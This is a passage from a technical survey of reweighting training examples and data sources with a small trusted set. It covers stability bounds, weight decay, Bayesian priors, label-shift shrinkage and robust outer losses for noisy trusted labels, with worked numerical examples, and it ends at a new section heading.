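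A small gap is useful only if the trusted loss is also low, and random search is very poor at lowering it when there are thousands of weights. Bao and colleagues show that with $T$ candidates, each made of $d$ weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected trusted loss exceeds the lowest possible one by at most $L\sqrt d/T^{1/d}$. With 2,000 weights, going from one candidate to 1,000 reduces this bound by about 0.3%, and halving it would take $2^{2000}$ candidates, a number with more than 600 digits. An upper bound doesn't prove that random search is this slow, but it is unlikely to be fast, because nearly all random points in 2,000 dimensions are far from any particular good one.

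### The experiment with mislabelled digits

Bao and colleagues tested this on MNIST, the handwritten digits from the class-imbalance experiment. They used 2,000 images as the large set, 200 as the trusted set and 1,000 for testing. Each image in the large set had a 50% chance of getting a wrong label, drawn evenly from the other nine digits. The model was a network with one hidden layer of 256 units. They averaged all results over five runs.

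The method overfitted when it took many outer and inner steps. With few steps it underfitted, because neither the model nor the weights had changed enough. Once $K$ was at least 64, the difference between the test loss and the trusted loss grew with $K$, as the theory predicts. When Bao and colleagues reduced the inner step size from 0.3 to 0.1, overfitting took 1,024 inner steps to appear. This also fits the theory, since $(1+\alpha\rho)^K$ depends mainly on the product of step size and number of steps.

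Random search didn't overfit at any setting they tried. But its trusted loss was clearly higher than that of unrolled differentiation, which may be why its test loss was also relatively poor. Random search also struggled to reduce the trusted loss on a second task, which involved learning about 200,000 parameters for turning images of handwritten symbols into features, with only 100 trusted images. It made no clear progress there even with 10,000 candidates.

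The result reversed when there was little to tune. On a toy problem with four outer parameters, ten training examples and two trusted ones, both methods fitted the trusted examples about equally well, but unrolled differentiation overfitted far more and did worse on new data. Although two trusted examples is an extreme case, it shows that having few outer parameters does not by itself prevent overfitting.

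The experiment is good evidence that overfitting the trusted set happens, but weaker evidence of how much it matters in practice. Bao and colleagues mostly discuss loss, and test loss can rise without any change in accuracy if a model becomes more confident about digits it already got wrong. The experiment also dates from 2021 and uses a tiny dataset, with ten times as many weights as trusted examples.

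For anyone with a small trusted set, the dependence on $m$ matters most, but the experiments test it only in part. For random search, Bao and colleagues varied the trusted set from 10 to 1,000 images and found that the gap approximately followed $1/\sqrt m$. They ran no matching test of the $1/m$ rule for unrolled differentiation.

### Weight decay on the logits or on the model

Since taking fewer steps can cause underfitting, Bao and colleagues looked for a way to reduce the gap without cutting steps. They tried two penalties, $\frac{\mu}{2}\sum_i\lambda_i^2$ added to the outer objective and $\frac{\nu}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ added to the inner objective, where $\mu$ and $\nu$ set the strengths.

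A logit of zero gives a weight of $\sigma(0)=0.5$, so the outer penalty pulls every example weight towards 0.5. If all the weights equalled 0.5, this would be ordinary training with gradients half as large. The penalty therefore provides a default weighting, which Ren and colleagues' algorithm lacks.

Suppose the trusted set pushes one logit up with a constant force of 0.02 and another with a force of 0.002. Without a penalty, both logits would keep rising and their weights would eventually approach 1. With $\mu=0.01$, a logit stops where the penalty's pull, $\mu\lambda$, equals the push. The first settles at 2, a weight of 0.88, and the second at 0.2, a weight of 0.55. The penalty therefore allows a high weight where the evidence is strong, but keeps the second example, whose push could easily be an accident of the particular 200 images, close to the default.

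In the theory, the outer penalty slightly shrinks any difference between the two runs at every step, which partly cancels the growth in the third step of the proof. This subtracts $\mu$ from $\gamma(1-1/m)$ in the formula for $\kappa$. In the earlier numerical example, setting $\mu$ to half of $\gamma(1-1/m)$ would lower $\kappa$ from 0.5 to one third, and the bound for 1,000 steps and 200 trusted examples from 0.31 to 0.14.

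The inner penalty does the same for the model. It reduces the magnification at each inner step from $1+\alpha\rho$ to $1+\alpha(\rho-\nu)$. With $\alpha=0.3$, $\rho=1$ and $\nu=0.1$, that is a drop from 1.3 to 1.27 per step, which reduces the total magnification after 64 steps by nearly four fifths. The penalty also makes wrong labels harder to memorize, which is the usual reason for weight decay and doesn't depend on the trusted set.

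In the experiments, each penalty reduced overfitting in most cases, and stronger penalties worked better within a range. Neither penalty was clearly better across the two tasks. Using both was usually slightly worse than using only the better one. Bao and colleagues suspect that once one penalty has dealt with the overfitting, the other mainly raises the trusted loss. They also warn that too strong a penalty, such as $\nu=0.1$, can make optimization unstable.

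It is probably better to start with the inner penalty, because most training code already includes it, and add the outer one only if the test loss still rises. The strength of either penalty needs tuning. Bao and colleagues used a separate tuning set as large as the trusted set, and adding its labels to the trusted set instead would have doubled that set's size.

Weight decay reduces overfitting to chance patterns in the trusted set, but it does much less about wrong or planted trusted labels. It separates strong pushes on the weights from weak ones, and consistently wrong labels can produce a strong push. In the earlier two-dimensional example, when 40% of the trusted labels were wrong, correctly labelled and mislabelled examples both had positive dot products with the mean trusted gradient. Weight decay would bring both groups' weights closer to 0.5, but it wouldn't take those of the mislabelled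 examples below it. A lower $\epsilon$ does reduce the harm each planted example can do. Bao and colleagues didn't test either wrong or planted labels.

### How well the assumptions match practice

The proof assumes a smooth loss, which rules out networks with ReLU units, but Bao and colleagues point out that smooth substitutes for ReLU work well. It also assumes a loss with a limited range, which the usual classification loss has only if the inputs and parameters stay within fixed limits. Even then the range can be large. A model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9, and setting $R=6.9$ raises the bound for random search from 0.13 to 0.91.

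The shrinking outer step size is a bigger problem. If step $t$ has size $a/t$, the sizes of the first 1,000 steps add up to only about 7.5 times the size of the first, so the schedule works as a kind of early stopping. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that this schedule differs from practice. For constant step sizes, with the whole trusted set used at every step, they prove a bound that grows exponentially with $T$. For instance, if the difference between two runs grows by up to 1% per step, it can grow 21,000-fold over 1,000 steps.

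Bao and colleagues' experiment is closer to this second case than the first. They drew batches of 100 from 200 trusted images, so a replaced image would be in about half of all batches and the two runs would start to differ almost immediately. The main bound relies on the runs staying identical for a while.

The main bounds also hold only in expectation, that is, on average over many trusted sets, whereas a real project has just one. For the case where each step uses the whole trusted set, Bao and colleagues do give a bound that holds with probability $1-\delta$. It adds

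$$(2\epsilon m+R)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

to $\epsilon$. With $m=200$, $R=1$ and 95% confidence, the total is 0.26 if $\epsilon=0.005$, but 1.87 if $\epsilon=0.05$. A guarantee for one particular trusted set therefore demands a much more stable method than a guarantee on average.

A follow-up by Ding and colleagues, *On Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Optimization Problem*, improves the bound's dependence on the trusted set's size $m$ from $\epsilon\sqrt m$ to $\epsilon\log m$. The new bound has large constants, so the improvement only matters for enormous trusted sets. For a loss between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence, the new bound exceeds 1 with fewer than about 470 trusted examples, even if the method is perfectly stable.

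### Without restarting the model

The least realistic assumption is the restart, since most practical methods, including those of Ren and colleagues and Shu and colleagues, train a single model from start to finish. The restart makes the proof much easier because the model then depends only on the current weights, so the proof only has to track how far apart the two runs' weights are. Without the restart, an early difference between the runs can persist in the model even if their weights later agree.

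Ding and colleagues therefore track the weights and the model together. With one inner step for each outer step, and step sizes that again shrink as $a/t$, they find a gap of the order of

$$\frac{T^{\,a\ell/(a\ell+1)}}{m}$$

where $\ell$ limits the curvature of both losses. This has the same form as the result of Bao and colleagues, so on paper dropping the restart does not change the basic picture. With $K$ inner steps, the exponent rises to $a\ell K/(a\ell K+1)$. If $a\ell=1$, it is 1/2 for one inner step and 8/9 for eight. Over 1,000 outer steps, that takes the power of $T$ from 32 to 464.

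These bounds fit example reweighting less well than they appear to. The proof treats the outer gradient as if it were as smooth as the trusted loss. But in reweighting, the meta-gradient also contains the gradients of the training examples, as in the product $\bar g\cdot g_i$, so its smoothness depends on those gradients too. Ding and colleagues leave approximations of the meta-gradient to future work.

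They also claim that the earlier proof is flawed because Bao and colleagues treat the trained model as if it didn't depend on the weights. This looks like a misreading, since Bao and colleagues define $L$ and $\gamma$ for the loss after inner training as a function of the weights, and calculate both by following the effect of the weights through all $K$ inner steps.

The follow-up has a more directly useful experiment, in which Ding and colleagues repeated the MNIST test without restarts, with 1,000 trusted images instead of 200 and an inner step size of 0.01. Eight inner steps per outer step were enough to make the test loss rise. The inner objective already included a regularization term, so such a term doesn't always prevent overfitting. When they cut the inner step size to 0.001, using 64 to 256 inner steps gave test results comparable to those with fewer steps.

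### Newer bounds

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*, also drop the restart, and they no longer need a loss with a limited range. (This is a different group from Zhang, Holtz and colleagues.) Their main change is to replace uniform stability with an average. They swap each trusted example in turn for a new one from the same distribution, and measure how far the learned weights and model parameters move on average. If the root mean square of that distance is at most $\epsilon'$, the expected gap is at most

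$$\epsilon'\sqrt{2\ell\,\mathrm{E}[\text{trusted loss}]}+\frac{\ell\,\epsilon'^2}{2}$$

where $\ell$ now limits the curvature of the outer loss. A low trusted loss makes this bound much tighter. With $\ell=1$ and $\epsilon'=0.1$, it is 0.105 for a trusted loss of 0.5 and 0.015 for a trusted loss of 0.005.

This doesn't justify driving the trusted loss to zero, because the extra steps would also increase $\epsilon'$. The benefit is largest when the trusted labels are right, because if many are wrong, a model can reach a low trusted loss only by fitting the errors. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report experiments that support their predictions about the number of steps and the size of the trusted set, which Bao and colleagues had tested only for random search.

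*Understanding the Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) also extends uniform stability, but to methods that split the same data several times. A replaced example can be in the training data in one split and in the trusted set in another, so the definition has to count both effects.

Averaging weakens the guarantee if someone may have tampered with the trusted set. Uniform stability covers the worst possible replacement, so it limits the harm from $k$ planted examples to $k\epsilon$. The average covers only replacements drawn from the same distribution as the honest examples. A method could have a very small $\epsilon'$ and still change greatly in response to one planted example that this distribution would almost never produce.

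## Konstantinov and Lampert, 2019: a penalty on uneven weights, and other priors

Training data often comes from identifiable sources, such as individual crowdworkers, shops or hospitals. In *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2019) give each source a single weight rather than weighting each example, so the trusted set has to determine perhaps 60 numbers instead of 50,000. They set the weights once, before training, based on how much each source differs from the trusted set, with a penalty on uneven weights. The method uses no meta-gradient, so it doesn't reuse the same trusted examples thousands of times.

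### Measuring disagreement

The discrepancy of source $i$ is the largest difference that any model $f$ in the chosen class can show between the two datasets:

$$d_i=\max_f\ \big|\,\text{mean loss of }f\text{ on source }i-\text{mean loss of }f\text{ on the trusted set}\,\big|$$

If all of a source's yes-or-no labels are inverted, a model that is right on 90% of the trusted examples is right on only about 10% of the source's examples, so the discrepancy is at least 0.8.

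With two classes, the discrepancy can be computed by flipping every label in the source, merging the result with the trusted set, and training a classifier on the mixture. The discrepancy is one minus the sum of the classifier's error rates on the two parts. If the source resembles the trusted set, a model that is right on one part is wrong on the other, so the error rates add up to about one and the discrepancy is near zero. Finding the best classifier exactly is too hard, so Konstantinov and Lampert use a squared loss as an approximation.

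### Where the penalty comes from

Let source $i$ have $n_i$ examples and weight $v_i$, with the weights non-negative and adding up to one. If the loss has range $R$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the trained model satisfies

$$\text{true loss}\ \le\ \text{lowest possible loss}+2\sum_i v_i d_i+6R\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2}}\,\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{v_i^2}{n_i}}+\text{complexity}$$

The complexity term measures how well the class of models can fit random labels. Konstantinov and Lampert expect it to be similar for every source, so they leave it out when choosing weights. They use the term with the square roots as the penalty.

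1. Each example in source $i$ has weight $v_i/n_i$. Replacing one changes the weighted training loss of any model by at most $Rv_i/n_i$.
2. The largest gap between weighted training loss and expected loss, over all models, therefore also changes by at most $Rv_i/n_i$.
3. McDiarmid's inequality turns such limits into a probability. If replacing example $k$ changes a quantity by at most $c_k$, the quantity exceeds its mean by $t$ or more with probability at most $\exp(-2t^2/\sum_k c_k^2)$.
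4. Source $i$ contributes $n_i$ examples, so $\sum_k c_k^2=R^2\sum_i n_i(v_i/n_i)^2=R^2\sum_i v_i^2/n_i$.
5. Setting the probability to $\delta/4$ and solving for $t$ gives $R\sqrt{\ln(4/\delta)/2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2/n_i}$.

The factor is 6 because the proof uses this amount three times for the trained model and three times for the best possible one.

The last square root is one over the square root of the effective sample size, so it grows as weight concentrates on fewer examples. The algorithm balances it against the discrepancies by minimizing

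$$\sum_i v_i d_i+\lambda\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{v_i^2}{n_i}}$$

where $\lambda$ now stands for the strength of the penalty. A very large $\lambda$ makes the weights proportional to the number of examples in each source, which is the same as pooling all the data. With $\lambda$ near zero, the closest source gets all the weight. Konstantinov and Lampert include the trusted set as one of the sources, and its discrepancy with itself is zero, so this amounts to training on the trusted set alone.

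Strictly, the bound covers only weights fixed in advance, but the algorithm uses the data to choose them. A bound that held for every possible choice of weights would require a larger penalty, especially with many sources.

### An example with three sources

Suppose sources A, B and C have 100 examples each and discrepancies $d_i$ of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. When all sources have the same size, $n_0$, the best weights are proportional to $\nu-d_i$, with negative values set to zero. The threshold $\nu$ makes the squares of the resulting values add up to $\lambda^2/n_0$.

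| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | A | B | C | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0 | 175 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 | 196 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 274 |
| 50 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 299 |

For a loss between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence, the bound itself implies $\lambda\approx4.4$. This would give A and B weights of 0.58 and 0.42 and exclude C. But with 300 examples, the penalty term in the bound is at least 0.51 even for equal weights, so the guarantee is very weak. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 7,900 effective examples.

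Suppose the trusted set is so small that the team gets the discrepancies of A and B the wrong way round, measuring 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B. At $\lambda=1$ all the weight moves from A to B, and the true weighted discrepancy doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. At $\lambda=10$ A and B only swap their weights of 0.43 and 0.37, which raises the true weighted discrepancy from 0.214 to 0.220. The mistake adds little to the discrepancy under the stronger penalty, but that penalty also gives C a fifth of the weight, so the total of 0.220 is still worse than the 0.2 at $\lambda=1$.

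### The size of the trusted set is missing from the penalty

The penalty depends on the number of training examples, $n_i$, not on the number of trusted ones, $m$. It protects against learning from too few training examples. A small trusted set causes a different error, because the algorithm estimates the discrepancies from it.

For one fixed model, the standard error of the trusted error rate is up to 0.05 with 100 examples and 0.022 with 500. The discrepancy is a maximum over many models, so chance tends to make it too high. The trusted set's discrepancy with itself is always zero, however, so the weighting favors it over sources that are just as good. Raising $\lambda$ can compensate for this bias.

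Planted examples have a limited effect on the exact discrepancy. Replacing one trusted example changes any model's trusted loss, and therefore each discrepancy, by at most $R/m$. With 100 trusted examples and a loss between 0 and 1, this limit is 0.01, however extreme the planted example is. But five planted examples could still make A and B look equally good, and the limit may not hold for the squared-loss approximation.

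### Experiments with corrupted sources

Konstantinov and Lampert first tested their weighting on Amazon reviews of 957 products, using linear models to predict whether each review was positive or negative. For each product, they had 100 trusted reviews and 100 reviews from every other product. Their weighting had an average error rate of 28.9%, compared with 30.1% for training on the trusted reviews alone and 31.2% for pooling all the reviews. The best alternative, which standardized the features of each source separately, had an error rate of 29.8%.

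The second test used photographs of animals and 85 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the animal is black. Konstantinov and Lampert split 30,000 photographs into 60 groups of 500, took one group as the trusted set, and corrupted some of the other 59. There were six types of corruption, including shuffled labels, labels all set to one class, and blurred images. They ran each of the 510 combinations of attribute and corruption 100 times. The table shows how many combinations had weighting beat pooling by more than the sum of the two methods' standard deviations.

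| Number of corrupted sources | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 55 | 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples in them corrupted | 115 | 267 | 370 | 438 | 468 | 479 | 484 |
| Half corrupted | 0 | 82 | 158 | 215 | 241 | 223 | 168 |
| A fifth corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Weighting was never clearly worse than pooling. When all 59 sources were entirely corrupted, weighting did about as well as training on the trusted set alone, which is the best result one could expect in that case.

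The bottom row matters most for ordinary label noise. If a fifth of the examples in a source are bad, a single weight for the source can't separate them from the good ones, and lowering that weight also downweights four good examples for every bad one. The method can therefore do almost nothing for a dataset whose errors are spread evenly across its sources.

The experiments also provide little evidence about how large the trusted set should be. It had 100 examples in one task and 500 in the other, always with correct labels, and Konstantinov and Lampert left the effect of its size to future work. They chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation on the trusted set, so they used the same 100 reviews to measure the discrepancies, to set the penalty and as training data.

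### Priors on example weights

A Bayesian prior is a probability distribution describing which weights are plausible before anyone looks at the data. *Robust Probabilistic Modeling with Bayesian Data Reweighting* (Wang, Kucukelbir and Blei, 2016) places priors on individual example weights and uses no trusted set.

They raise the probability that the model assigns to each example to the power $w_i$. When the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, as it usually is in classification, this is the same as multiplying the loss by $w_i$. The most probable weights and model parameters then maximize

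$$\ln p(\theta)+\ln p(w)-\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

Without the prior $p(w)$, setting every weight to zero would remove the whole loss. The prior penalizes lowering a weight, and only for examples with a high loss does the reduction in loss outweigh that penalty.

Wang and colleagues consider three priors. A Beta prior keeps each weight between 0 and 1, and is the most cautious of the three because no example can count for more than it would in ordinary training. In several experiments they used Beta(0.1, 0.01), which has a mean of 0.91 and puts nearly all its probability close to 0 or 1, so it suits data in which each example is either good or bad.

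A Dirichlet prior fixes the sum of the weights, so raising one weight lowers others. The prior is scaled to make the average weight 1. A larger concentration parameter, $a$, makes the weights more even. The standard deviation of each weight is about $1/\sqrt a$, which is 1 for $a=1$ and 0.1 for $a=100$.

A Gamma prior has no upper limit on the weights, and Wang and colleagues advise against it in practice. It does give a simple formula for the most probable weight, though:

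$$w_i=\frac{a-1}{b+\ell_i}$$

With $a=b+1$, the weight is $b/(b+\ell_i)$, which equals 1 for an example with no loss. For $b=2$, losses of 0.1, 2 and 6.9 give weights of 0.95, 0.50 and 0.22. For $b=20$, a stronger prior, they give 0.995, 0.91 and 0.74. The weighted loss $b\ell_i/(b+\ell_i)$ never exceeds $b$, so one very implausible example can't dominate training.

This is a curve from loss to weight, as in the method of Shu and colleagues, but its shape comes from the prior rather than from a trusted set. The method therefore can't overfit a trusted set, but it treats whatever pattern explains most of the data as correct.

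That works well when the errors are a minority and look very different from the rest of the data. In a simulation of network waiting times with a true average of 5, Wang and colleagues replaced a quarter of the 100 measurements with values averaging 50. The ordinary model estimated the average at about 18, and the reweighted one at about 5.

A second simulation shows the drawback. Family history predicted colour blindness strongly in men and hardly at all in women, and the model wasn't given anyone's sex. Women were in the minority, and reweighting recovered the pattern for men by treating many of the women's records as errors. On real film-viewing data, reweighting gave low weights to enthusiasts who watched films of every kind. Their records were correct but unusual, and distinguishing them from mistakes would require outside information, such as a trusted set.

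### How a prior becomes a penalty

To use a prior together with a trusted set, apply Bayes' rule. The probability of the weights given the trusted labels is proportional to the probability of those labels under the trained model, multiplied by the prior. Taking negative logarithms and dividing by $m$ gives the outer objective with one extra term:

$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m t_j\big(\theta^*(w)\big)\;-\;\frac1m\ln p(w)$$

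The prior stays the same, but its influence on the average loss falls as $1/m$. For independent normal priors with mean 1 and variance $\tau^2$, for example, the penalty is $\frac{1}{2m\tau^2}\sum_i(w_i-1)^2$. The weight decay that Bao and colleagues put on the logits also corresponds to a normal prior, so a team that doubles its trusted set should halve the strength $\mu$.

For a single weight, the result is easy to write down. Suppose the average trusted loss is lowest at $\hat w$ and rises as $\frac k2(w-\hat w)^2$ on either side. With the normal prior, the best weight is

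$$w=1+s\,(\hat w-1),\qquad s=\frac{m}{m+m_0},\qquad m_0=\frac{1}{k\tau^2}$$

Here $m_0$ is the number of trusted examples at which the data and the prior count equally. If $m_0=100$ and the trusted set alone would give a weight of zero, the penalized weight is 0.91 with 10 trusted examples, 0.5 with 100 and 0.09 with 1,000.

With 50,000 free weights, one example barely affects the trusted loss, so $k$ is tiny and $m_0$ is very large. A single weight would hardly move from 1. Weights can still move together when many examples affect the trusted loss in the same way, which is the kind of evidence a small trusted set can provide.

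The $1/m$ rule is right only for sampling error. Adding trusted examples doesn't correct for a fixed share of wrong labels, so a team that doubts its trusted labels should keep some penalty no matter how many trusted examples it has.

### Shrinking class weights when data is scarce

Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, tested this kind of shrinkage on a simpler problem. In a label shift, class frequencies differ between the training data and the data the model will be used on (the target data), but each class's examples look the same in both. For instance, a disease might be more common in one country than another but have the same symptoms in both. The correct weight for each class, called its importance weight, is its frequency in the target data divided by its frequency in the training data, so ten classes need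 only ten weights.

The target data has no labels, so Azizzadenesheli and colleagues estimate the weights from a classifier's predictions. They train the classifier and use labelled training data to measure how often it mistakes each class for each of the others. They then count its predictions on the target data and look for class weights that would explain those counts, with a penalty on weights far from 1. Finally, they shrink the estimate further toward 1 with the formula above, $w=1+s(\hat w-1)$.

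Their bound on the extra error caused by the weights is

$$(1-s)\,\lVert w^{\text{true}}-1\rVert+s\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits the estimation error and falls as either dataset grows. The first term is the cost of ignoring part of a real shift, and the second is the cost of trusting a poor estimate. Because the expression is linear in $s$, it is always lowest at $s=0$ or $s=1$. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they recommend full weights once the number of target examples reaches

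$$\frac{1}{D^2\left(\sigma-1/\sqrt{n}\right)^2}$$

and equal weights below that. $D$ is the largest shift the team wants to guard against, and $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of the confusion table, which is low if the classifier mixes up some classes. With 1,000 training examples and $D=1$, a perfect classifier for ten equally common classes has $\sigma=0.1$ and needs about 210 target examples. Halving $\sigma$ raises this to almost 3,000.

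In practice, partial shrinkage worked better than an abrupt switch. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues trained on 1,000 handwritten digits in which five classes each made up 1% of the data, while all ten were equally common in the target data, so the correct weights were 10 for the rare digits and 0.53 for the others. With very few target examples, equal weights gave the best accuracy. With between 10 and 500, an intermediate $s$ was best; $s=0.5$, for example, would change the correct weights to 5.5 and 0.76. Above 1,000, full weights were best. When the initial classifier was worse, full weights needed more target examples to become the best choice.

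This is direct evidence that weights should stay closer to equal when they are estimated from little data. But the target examples were unlabelled, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of wrong trusted labels. The method also can't single out a mislabelled image, because all images with the same label share a weight. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues also found cases where training without weights beat their method.

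### What a prior near equality protects

Shrinking weights towards equality also keeps weight on wrong labels. Suppose 40% of the labels in the large set are wrong, and the weights that best fit the trusted set are, correctly, 1 for good examples and 0 for bad ones. With $m_0=100$, the bad examples keep 38% of the total weight when there are 10 trusted examples, 25% when there are 100 and 6% when there are 1,000. So with the smallest trusted set, the prior prevents almost all overfitting but also removes almost all the benefit of reweighting. In a network large enough to fit every label, a wrong label with even a small positive weight may do as much harm as one with full weight.

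A prior that allows weights of zero, such as Beta(0.1, 0.01) on each example's weight, therefore makes more sense for noisy labels. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) instead penalizes the squared difference between the total weight and a target of 0.005 per example. For 50,000 examples, the target is 250. The weights can reach it with 0.005 on every example or with 1 on 250 examples and 0 on the rest, so the penalty doesn't stop the weight from concentrating.

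Zhang, Luo and colleagues tested several methods on photographs of faces with biased labels. BADS, an earlier Bayesian method with the same kind of prior, was more accurate than ordinary bilevel reweighting in four of six comparisons, but less accurate than ordinary training on all the data in four of the six. Their own method did better, but it also aligns the results for different demographic groups, so the improvement can't be attributed to the prior alone.

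They also replaced the trusted labels with predictions from CLIP, a pretrained image model. On one dataset, with 40% label bias, this lowered the accuracy of one version of their method from 85.9% to 84.7%. The small drop suggests the method can tolerate some errors in the trusted labels, although CLIP may have made few errors on a task as easy as recognizing gender.

### A prior on the mix of text for a language model

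Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, apply a prior to the 17 types of text in the Pile, a public collection for training language models. A validation set plays the part of the trusted set. They learn a probability distribution over mixtures rather than a single mixture, and maximize

$$\mathrm{E}_{q}\big[\ln p(\text{validation data}\mid w)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\Vert\,p\big)$$

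where $q$ is the learned distribution and $p$ is a uniform prior over all possible mixtures. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from the prior. It becomes very large if $q$ puts all its probability on one mixture, so it keeps the distribution spread out.

The validation text came from Pile-CC, the web-page part of the collection. When Yuan and colleagues removed the probability distribution and learned the 17 weights directly, nearly all the weight went to Pile-CC. With the distribution, Pile-CC got 0.59 and Wikipedia 0.31. Removing the distribution removed both the random sampling of mixtures and the penalty, so the comparison doesn't show which of them had kept the weight from concentrating on Pile-CC.

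The collapse was also less harmful than it looks. Yuan and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on different mixtures and averaged each model's scores on 13 benchmarks. Their mixture scored 48.5%, and Pile-CC alone scored 47.8%. Web pages cover so many subjects that fitting them too closely does limited harm, but that may not be true of a narrower trusted set.

Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Zhang, Luo and colleagues vary the size of the trusted set in their main experiments. *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026) describes a small simulation with 50 good data points and 200 biased ones. One Bayesian weighting method came close to the true value there, but its estimate was still pulled slightly towards the biased points. *TRACE* (2026), a method for combining results from several studies, puts no prior on the source weights and estimates them directly to save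 computation. The 2019 experiment with unlabelled digits is still the clearest test of how much to shrink weights as data becomes scarce.

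## Ghosh and Lan, 2021: a robust outer loss for a trusted set with wrong labels

Caps, weight decay and priors limit how the trusted set can change the weights, but they don't stop wrong trusted labels from shifting the mean trusted gradient. To address this, Ghosh and Lan keep Meta-Weight-Net's small weighting function but compute the trusted loss as mean absolute error (MAE) instead of the usual cross-entropy. If the wrong trusted labels are spread evenly across all classes, their effects on the expected MAE gradient cancel. With MAE, a trusted set with 60% uniform label noise worked as well as a clean one in Ghosh and Lan's experiments.

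### Cross-entropy, MAE and symmetric losses

A classifier gives each of $K$ classes a probability. Let $p_y$ be the probability it gives to an example's label $y$. The two losses are

$$\ell_{\text{CE}}=-\ln p_y,\qquad \ell_{\text{MAE}}=(1-p_y)+\sum_{k\ne y}p_k=2(1-p_y)$$

MAE sums the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and their targets, which are 1 for the label and 0 for every other class. It never exceeds 2, while cross-entropy has no upper limit. When the model gives the label a probability of 0.001, MAE is 1.998 and cross-entropy is 6.9.

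A loss is symmetric if its sum over all $K$ possible labels is the same for every prediction. For MAE the sum is always $2(K-1)$, or 18 with ten classes, because the probabilities add up to one. Cross-entropy isn't symmetric. With ten classes, its sum is 23.0 if the model gives every class 0.1, and 62.2 if it gives one class 0.991 and the others 0.001 each.

*Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) extended this condition from two classes to many. It proved that under uniform noise, the model that minimizes the expected symmetric loss on noisy labels also minimizes it on clean ones. Ghosh and Lan apply the same idea to the meta-gradient.

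### Why uniform errors cancel

Ghosh and Lan define uniform noise as follows: with probability $\eta$, a class drawn uniformly from all $K$ classes replaces each trusted label. For fixed model parameters, let $t_j(c)$ be the loss on trusted image $j$ if its label is $c$, and let $y_j$ be its true label.

1. The label stays as it is with probability $1-\eta$, and otherwise each class is equally likely. The expected gradient for the image is therefore
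$$(1-\eta)\,\nabla t_j(y_j)+\frac{\eta}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\nabla t_j(c)$$
2. A sum of gradients is the gradient of the sum, so the second term is $\eta/K$ times the gradient of $\sum_c t_j(c)$.
3. For a symmetric loss, that sum is a constant and its gradient is zero.
4. Averaging over the trusted images, the expected trusted gradient is $(1-\eta)\,\bar g$, where $\bar g$ is the gradient with clean labels.
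5. The meta-gradient for weight $i$ is $-\alpha\,\bar g\cdot g_i$, so it shrinks by the same factor for every example. As long as $\eta$ is below 1, no expected push on a weight changes sign.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the wrong trusted labels had gradient (−1, 1) and pulled the mean sideways. That can't happen here because, by step 3, the gradients for all ten possible labels add up to zero. If the true label's gradient is (1, 0), the nine wrong ones average (−1/9, 0). At $\eta=0.6$, 46% of the labels are right and 54% are wrong, so the mean is $(0.46-0.54/9,\ 0)=(0.4,\ 0)$. The training example with gradient (−0.6, 0.8) then gets an expected push of −0.24, instead of the −0.6 it would get if every label were right, and still loses weight.

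Some papers exclude the true class when drawing the noisy label. With that definition, Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry get a factor of $1-\eta K/(K-1)$, which is positive for noise rates below 90% with ten classes. The example above has a noise rate of 54% under this definition, and the factor is again 0.4.

The proof makes no assumption about the large set, so the labels there can be wrong in any pattern. The classifier can still train with cross-entropy, which is useful because MAE is a poor loss for training a deep network. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018) found that MAE made training difficult even on clean labels, much more so on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Ghosh and Lan argue that a weighting function with one input and one hidden layer is simple enough to train with MAE.

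### The price in trusted examples

The errors cancel only on average, and at 60% noise the remaining signal is 0.4 times as large. If the variance stays the same, measuring the signal equally well takes $1/0.4^2=6.25$ times as many trusted examples. In the earlier illustration, the dot products had a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a clean trusted set of 1,000 gave an update the wrong sign 0.1% of the time. At 60% noise this rises to about 10%, and getting back to 0.1% would take 6,250 trusted examples.

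So at noise rate $\eta$, a noisy trusted label is worth about $(1-\eta)^2$ of a clean one: 0.64 at 20% noise, 0.36 at 40% and 0.16 at 60%. By this rule, clean labels are a better purchase than labels with 60% noise if they cost less than six times as much.

Ghosh and Lan also show that label noise adds at most $2\eta\rho^2/b$ to the variance of the trusted gradient, where $b$ is the number of trusted examples in a batch and $\rho$ is the maximum length of a gradient. They then prove that the weighting function still converges and that the number of steps needed grows as $1/(1-\eta)^2$.

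However, the convergence proof assumes that new label errors are drawn at every step. A real trusted set has the same errors throughout training, so if "cat" happens to be overrepresented among its wrong labels, that excess doesn't average out. Reusing the same trusted images also makes the model's parameters depend on their errors, whereas the cancellation assumes the two are independent. The small weighting function should limit this dependence, since it can't single out training examples that happen to match particular errors.

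### How hard each trusted example pulls

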